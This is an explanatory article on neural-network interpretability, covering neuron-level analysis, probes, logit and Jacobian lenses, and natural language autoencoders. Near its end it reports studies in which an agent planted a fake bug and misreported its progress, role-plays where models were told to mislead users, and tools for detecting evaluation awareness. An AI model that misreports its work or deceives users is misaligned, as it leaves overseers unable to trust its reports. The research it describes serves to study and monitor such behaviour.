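If Cammarata is right, reading a network takes considerably less work. A sparse autoencoder is an approximation that researchers have to train for each model and then check against the original. Neurons require neither step because they are the parts the model computes with. Cammarata adds that explanations of neighbouring neurons constrain each other as in a crossword, so the work should get easier as more of the network becomes clear. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels that idea highly speculative.

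### What the percentages count

The essay attracted a lot of attention for its numbers. They come from different tests.

| Model and year | What the researchers examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A written explanation predicted the neuron's values well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% |
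| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | A preliminary audit of neuron poles | The pole had one main job | About 90% |

The first figure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and write an explanation. GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's value at each token from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the guesses and the true values. The 1.7 per cent were the neurons that scored above 0.7, at which the guesses account for about half the variation in the true values. Cammarata calls this their most generous measure.

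It is much easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to pass the 2023 test. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. It has one main meaning, but a person who knew only "Titanic" would guess many of its weaker values wrong, so the neuron could fail the test. The 1.7 per cent figure was probably too low even by that test, because GPT-4 was a poor explainer by today's standards. The main problem with comparing 1.7 and 70 per cent is that they come from different tests. The sample of 500 is large enough, since it gives the 70 per cent figure a margin of error of only about four points either way.

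The figure for Qwen3-32B also comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for another counts as two clean poles, where an earlier count might have recorded one neuron with two meanings. Cammarata found two related jobs in about another 7 per cent of the poles, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He concedes that the shares depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He would rather have given no single score, but early readers wanted a rough number. The blog thezvi reviewed the essay mostly favourably but rejected the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a comparison of unlike things.

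### Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was nearly as enthusiastic, though he acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which is relevant when weighing this praise.

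Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Nanda and Cammarata can agree about everything the "iy" neuron responds to and how it grew. That history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but if a later neuron puts weight on the "iy" neuron, a researcher still cannot tell from the weight whether the letters or the home repairs matter.

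Nanda also worries that neurons may play a different role in combination than they do alone. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all, and a computation may involve hundreds of neurons at once. This seems the most serious objection, because it would hold even if every neuron had only one meaning.

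*Media Monitor* (2026), in a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives two more. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent probably measure different things. A researcher can name most of the neurons and still be unable to say how they work together to produce an answer.

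Cammarata conceded part of this. He said that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He answered the charge that he had only a hunch by saying that technical results were on the way.

### The technical paper and the work around it

Goodfire published them on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token.

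They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts to zero at every step. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. So on any given token, the predictions depend mostly on a small minority of the neurons. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

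Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is not hard to distinguish from a random one. A stricter test switched the neuron off and put in values guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a substitute could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

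This partly answers Potts, since experiments now support the claims, which are also more modest than those in the essay. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing. Their descriptions work best for the strongest firings, roughly those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The sparsity figures came from one model, and a check on others gave less favourable results. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post from 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The Qwen model had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in its active experts, or 7.8 per cent. In Gemma 3, a family of models without experts, the share was 37.9 per cent for the smallest model and 21.5 per cent for the largest. The share falls with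 size, as Cammarata would hope, but the number of neurons matters more for explaining a particular answer, and that number rises. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Other groups had independently been moving back towards neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported in January that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. This removes one of the main reasons for training the autoencoder.

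Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons output. A neuron in an MLP multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its current value and adds the result to the residual stream, so its contribution varies only in sign and size, whatever made it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that contributes the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs are as odd a mixture as cats and cars, but its output has one simple function. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons,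 most of which represent something related to the fact.

Part of the earlier confusion may therefore have arisen because researchers looked mainly at what makes neurons fire. This does not resolve Nanda's worry about combinations, and recall through many neurons is itself a combination, though apparently a readable one.

Neurons have done about as well on practical tasks as one could expect of something that needs no training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, as the autoencoder features had at Google DeepMind. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A researcher who knows what she is looking for and has examples of it is still better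 off training a direction. Without examples, neurons now look like the better place to start, and learned features are worth training mainly where the neurons turn out to mix unrelated concepts.

### Networks trained to be readable

All of these methods start from a network that has already been trained. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that serious decisions should instead be made with models people can understand directly. The paper is titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, while one that agreed 90 per cent of the time would be wrong in one case out of ten, and the user would not know which.

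Her main example was predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. Courts in Florida used COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Rudin and her colleagues had found a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. Anyone can read the whole model and object to it. Rules like these need inputs that already mean something, such as age, but a single pixel or token means very little by itself. Rudin discussed readable networks for images, but she had no readable model comparable to a chatbot.

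OpenAI tried something closer to that in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One model had learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the right mark, single or double, and the researchers could follow the whole procedure. Two neurons in an early layer detect the quotation mark and which kind it is, and a later attention step copies the kind to the place where the text ends. But such models need much more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

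Cammarata's essay suggests an easier way, at least for images. He retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the original's last layer. He estimates that 99 to 100 per cent are interpretable in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, neurons covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things, so a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several. He says it is the first network of any real complexity he feels he mostly understands. This is his own judgement of his own network, but he has put it online for others to browse.

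## Read a hidden state with a probe or a lens

Once researchers have settled on units, they can study what a model represents while it processes a particular input, mostly with two fairly simple tools, probes and lenses. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the hidden state. Researchers have to choose the property in advance and train the probe on labelled examples. A lens is a fixed calculation that turns the hidden state into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output. It needs no labels, but its output is limited to words.

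### How to fit a probe

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence. She collects a few hundred sentences and labels each one as past or not past. She runs the model on all of them and records the hidden state h at one layer and one position, such as the last token. Then she fits a weight for every number in the hidden state, so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

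comes out close to 1 for the past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. Here w · h is the weighted sum of the hidden numbers, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w are a direction in the hidden state, like those in the previous section, except that labelled examples have picked it out.

Finally, she tests the probe on sentences she kept out of the fitting. A hidden state often has thousands of numbers, and a probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), for example, used 80 per cent of its 200 examples per task for fitting and the rest for testing.

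A probe that passes this test has found information in the hidden state, but the model may not be using it. Network B, the small XOR network that compares its inputs, is an example. Its hidden state is (1, 0) when only the first input is on and (0, 1) when only the second is. The probe h1 - h2 gives 1 in the first case and -1 in the second, so it identifies which input is on without error. But the network's output is h1 + h2, which is 1 in both cases. Adding the probe's direction, (1, -1), to the state (0, 1) gives (1, 0). This changes the probe's reading from -1 to 1, but the output is still 1.

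Network A counts its inputs, so when only one input is on, the hidden state is (1, 0) whichever input it is. No probe of any kind can read which one is on, because the hidden state is the same in both cases. In real models, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that information is missing, because the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum picks out. For example, no linear probe on the two raw inputs can detect whether exactly one of them is on, even though the inputs determine the answer.

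### Probes on the Pythia models

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. Xun used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Every copy did four kinds of task, giving 192 combinations of size, training step and task.

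For each combination, Xun measured how well a probe could read the target property from the hidden state, how well the model's own output scores separated the same cases, and whether pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction moved the output towards the right answer. Xun compared this push with pushes of the same length in random directions at the same place. The first two measures give the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

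The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own outputs improved much more slowly, rising in the largest model from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. Pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the output away from the right answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it moved the output towards the right answer, but this effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 combinations would cross Xun's threshold for a clear effect by chance.

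Xun states in the subtitle that representations become readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is better supported than the claim that they become causal, because the push still had no detectable effect at any size at the last training step. Xun tried only one simple kind of push, at one place in the model, but reports that stronger pushes did no better. In the two largest models, even the biggest effect in the experiment would have been too small to tell from noise. A probe can read the property almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, when the model can hardly answer the question, so the property may be a surface feature of the prompt that the model has little reason to use.

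Other information takes longer to become readable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes on the same family of models to look for an association set up within the text, where a guess would be right one time in six. The probes' accuracy rose during training in the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but at 160 million and 410 million it ended no better than guessing. Xun's practical conclusion probably still holds that a probe can be good at warning of a problem and still be useless for changing the model's behaviour.

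### The logit lens

A language model already contains a way of turning a hidden state into words. To score the possible next tokens, it rescales the residual stream after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed doing the same thing to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

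logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens can sometimes work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so what a middle layer adds may still be there at the end. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method assumes a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption is often wrong. The lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens over others, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

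Suppose a model can output only the words "cat" and "dog" and has a hidden state of two numbers. At the output, the first number is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". A middle layer stores "cat" in the second number, and the later layers swap the two. If the middle state is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "dog", although the model will output "cat".

One fix, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. But this teaches the lens to predict the final answer, which can hide the intermediate steps. When a question's answer is "red" and the unstated intermediate step is "Mars", the lens shows "red" from fairly early layers onward and mostly omits "Mars".

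### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured what the later layers do to a hidden state, using a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. In the model with two words, raising the second number in the middle raises the first number at the end, and vice versa, so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the state (0, 1) by this table gives (1, 0), which correctly reads as "cat".

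In a real model the Jacobian is different for every text. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over every position t in a text, every position t′ from there to the end, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each that resemble the model's training data. Averaging separates what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say from the use that one particular context makes of it. The lens is then

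lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the hidden state unchanged. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably than either older lens, and ten texts were enough for it to do better. The Jacobian lens is still an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), an outside mathematical analysis, relates the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and works out how much the two differ because of nonlinear processing and unevenly distributed hidden states.

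The output is a list of words for each layer at each position in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and finally the answer, 49. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, the lists are mostly noise up to about 38% of the model's depth, then name concepts related to the task until about 92%, and after that show the next word. A word near the top means that, averaged over many contexts, states like this one make the model more likely to say that word now or later, though it may not say it this time.

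Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector. The team defines the J-space as the hidden states that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. Any hidden state can be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder, which is much larger. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's hidden states.

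### Swapping soccer for rugby

By construction, the lens finds directions that affect what the model says on average. Whether a particular model relies on them for a particular answer is a separate question, and network B is a reminder that it needs its own test. Gurnee and colleagues tested it mainly by swapping one concept for another. If V holds the lens vectors of two words and c is the amount of each in the hidden state h, the swapped state is

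h′ = h + V(c′ - c)

where c′ is the same two amounts exchanged. Everything else in h stays the same.

They first tested verbal report by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered soccer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model said rugby.

The second was of silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to 8. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping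 the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model worked out the spider first, and that the swap did not work merely because the vector for "spider" already contained some "8".

To test whether the J-space has a special role, the team also found each concept's direction without the lens. For the report experiment, they recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered a request to tell them about the concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. For the reasoning experiment, they built a simple probe from prompts that imply the same middle step in different words. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

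| What they swapped | Report: new word among the model's top five | Reasoning: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for about 6 to 7 per cent of the typical direction in the report test and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test, yet it produced most of the effect. This may help explain why pushing along a probe's direction so often does nothing. Most of what a probe reads can be real information about the concept that has little influence on the answer.

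The swaps also fail fairly often. In another test, the team made swaps such as replacing "France" with "China", then checked whether the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The same swap should work for every question if they all rely on one shared representation. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose vectors were only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

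Instructions can also change what appears in the lens. When the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the lens's top word partway through "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² - 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and later "seven". Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less than those it was told to think about, but more than those the instructions didn't mention.

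When the model was given a blunter order not to think about something, the concept nearly always appeared. The word "damn" also appeared on 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to obey. They have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear, and the instruction alone might cause it.

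### What the J-space is not needed for

The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from passages in Spanish. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The results were similar across eight passages.

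The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. So a word in the readout, like a successful probe, doesn't show whether the model uses that information for the task, and an intervention is needed to find out.

Some information appears in the lens only when the model is asked about it. A model that continues text with fixed line lengths has to keep track of how many characters it has written. When the team asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. While the model was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared, and the same swap did not move the line breaks.

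They then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Accuracy on the questions with a hidden middle step fell to near zero when the band was widest. The model was almost as good as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a text. Its performance at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Its performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps could hold the intermediate results.

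In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says that the model without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" but could still do things like recall simple facts. In the full results, however, TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was among the tasks on which the model did much worse. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they accept that this is partly a matter of definition, and they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

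### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

If a model reasons silently through things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had the model work on ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, interrupted it at a random point in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model first wrote its reply with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same reply without them. They trained it only on the words of the reply, so it got no practice in behaving better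 on the task itself.

The tests that followed did not include a request for a reflection. In one, the model was put into 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and was then asked for a progress report. Another model graded the reports from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. In a second test of 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

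Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens output. When the team removed the vectors for 176 of these words, the score on the fake bugs went back up to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors.

The role-plays support the idea less well. Removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of training's effect on the role-plays must have come through something else, whether other words or processes the lens does not capture.

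### The comparison with the brain

The name "workspace" comes from a theory about the brain. In this theory many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. Anthropic invited two neuroscientists who helped to develop it, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcomed the parallel but listed several differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops, for example, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. (Whether any of this bears on consciousness is a further question, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.)

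They also tested whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts, or gradually. In an added experiment, they gave the model a blend of two country names in place of one. In the early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to one country or the other. They first measured this without the lens, so the result is some evidence that the boundary at layer 38 comes from the model and not just from the lens.

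Another of their suggestions led to a test of avoiding a word. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or another country. Removing the vector for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to fail when it was supposed to avoid the name. The model apparently needs the early representation to avoid the word.

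Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 active concepts was suspiciously many, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. Many of the words turned out to be aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

Others have begun to use the method. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a contribution by Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), outside researchers applied the lens to open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They counted a name as present if it ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, then subtracted the rate for a comparison name, a sensible precaution with lists this long. They had to compute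 a new lens for the instruction-trained Gemma because the public one was made from the model before that training.

### What a list of words leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, can therefore appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and whoever reads the output has to notice that the two belong together. The researchers have a way of building vectors for phrases but expect that others can improve on it. They also acknowledge that some readouts make no sense, even in the layers where the lens usually works, and they have not measured how often this happens.

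The lens's results also depend on which words researchers look for. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers used the lens to detect whether a model represented that it was being tested. The lens did barely better than chance with Anthropic's word list and clearly better with a longer one.

Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes the noise in the first third of the network. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something that is lost because a single averaged matrix is too crude a substitute for all the later layers.

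Even a clean readout only lists which concepts are active. Someone who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell from the list how the model has related them.

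## Translate a hidden state into sentences

A sentence can express how concepts are related, but nobody knows the right sentence for a hidden state, so there are no correct answers to train a translator on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the need for correct answers by training one language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt state is close to the original. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder.

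### The round trip

The verbalizer is the model that describes a hidden state, and the reconstructor is the model that rebuilds the hidden state from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt containing an instruction to explain a vector and one placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's stored list of numbers with the rescaled hidden state. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from. It reads the description, and a trained calculation turns its own hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original hidden state.

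Plain copies of a language model can't do this. The model has never processed a late-layer hidden state in place of a token, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden state from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are informed guesses about the hidden state. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

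The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The verbalizer writes a description z of a hidden state h, the reconstructor R turns it into R(z), and the reward is higher the smaller the squared distance between the two states. Training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Meanwhile it adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same distance:

loss = average of ‖h - R(z)‖²

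This formula does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as the reconstruction of the state kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep the verbalizer writing English.

To report how well the round trip works, the team uses the fraction of variance explained:

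FVE = 1 - (average of ‖h - R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h - h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that always returns this average. If that error is 0.8 and the autoencoder's is 0.2, the fraction of variance explained is 1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best of these autoencoders therefore lose about a fifth of the variance, and the score doesn't show which part is lost.

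The method also requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for one mid-sized open model, Gemma-3-27B, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### From rabbit to mouse

The team's introductory example is a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with a line about a starving rabbit. The description of the model's hidden state at the line break, before it writes the second line, already mentions a rabbit several times and suggests endings that rhyme with "grab it".

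That could be a lucky guess. Anyone who reads about a carrot and needs a rhyme for "grab it" may think of a rabbit, and the verbalizer is itself a language model that can make the same guess. To find out whether the model was relying on such a plan, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gives a direction from rabbit to mouse:

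Δ = R(z_edited) - R(z_original)

They added this direction to the real hidden state at the line break, and nowhere else:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the length of h. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not work in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, but the researchers used a layer where earlier work had located the plan. The state they read in Opus 4.6 may hold only part of the plan, or the reconstructor may have lost some of it.

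The successes may also have a simpler explanation. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the push might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment is less open to this explanation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random push of the same kind, even though the edit added no number to the text. The behaviour itself was fragile, however, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

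### False details and true themes

The description that named the rabbit also quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fluent, specific statements that are false are called confabulations. To study how often and where they occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text.

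Claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about its details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most of the false claims were related to the text in this way. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods.

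Repetition is a useful sign, but the repeated claims are hardly independent, because neighbouring hidden states share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may repeat a mistake. More importantly, the researchers could check only claims about the text. People read a hidden state to learn what the model is working out or intends, and they can't check those claims against the text. The errors about the text give some reason to distrust them. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which is a problem for a method that judges descriptions by reconstruction.

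### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

The team found that, on average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The reconstructor can therefore help separate true claims from false ones to a limited extent, but the difference was too noisy to be much use for single claims.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a harder test of this in July, using a publicly available autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. If the reconstruction depends on a claim, changing that claim should make the reconstruction noticeably worse. This happened for about 2 per cent of the claims, or 4 per cent with the most lenient threshold.

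Yet the descriptions as a whole rebuilt the state well, with a score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing them lowered the score only to 0.75, but blanking out the content words lowered it to 0.04, so the reconstructor relied on the gist. The hidden state itself may contain little else, because probes recovered specific facts from it only about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. If so, when a verbalizer describes the state in specific sentences, many of the details must come from somewhere other than the state.

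The 2 per cent is a lower bound, as Dingeto acknowledges, because the test is not very sensitive. Also, changing a claim that was already false should not make the reconstruction worse, and in another of Dingeto's tests about three-quarters of the claims were false. But even if all the claims the reconstruction depended on were true, they would be only about 8 per cent of the true claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft from October, explains the result geometrically. Denamganaï also used a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, and treated its descriptions of 40 conversations as true. In all 320 comparisons, the autoencoder rebuilt a hidden state better from its own description than from a description of another conversation. When the alternative differed from the original in a single claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original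 gave the better reconstruction only 60 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations in that test, this is not clearly better than chance.

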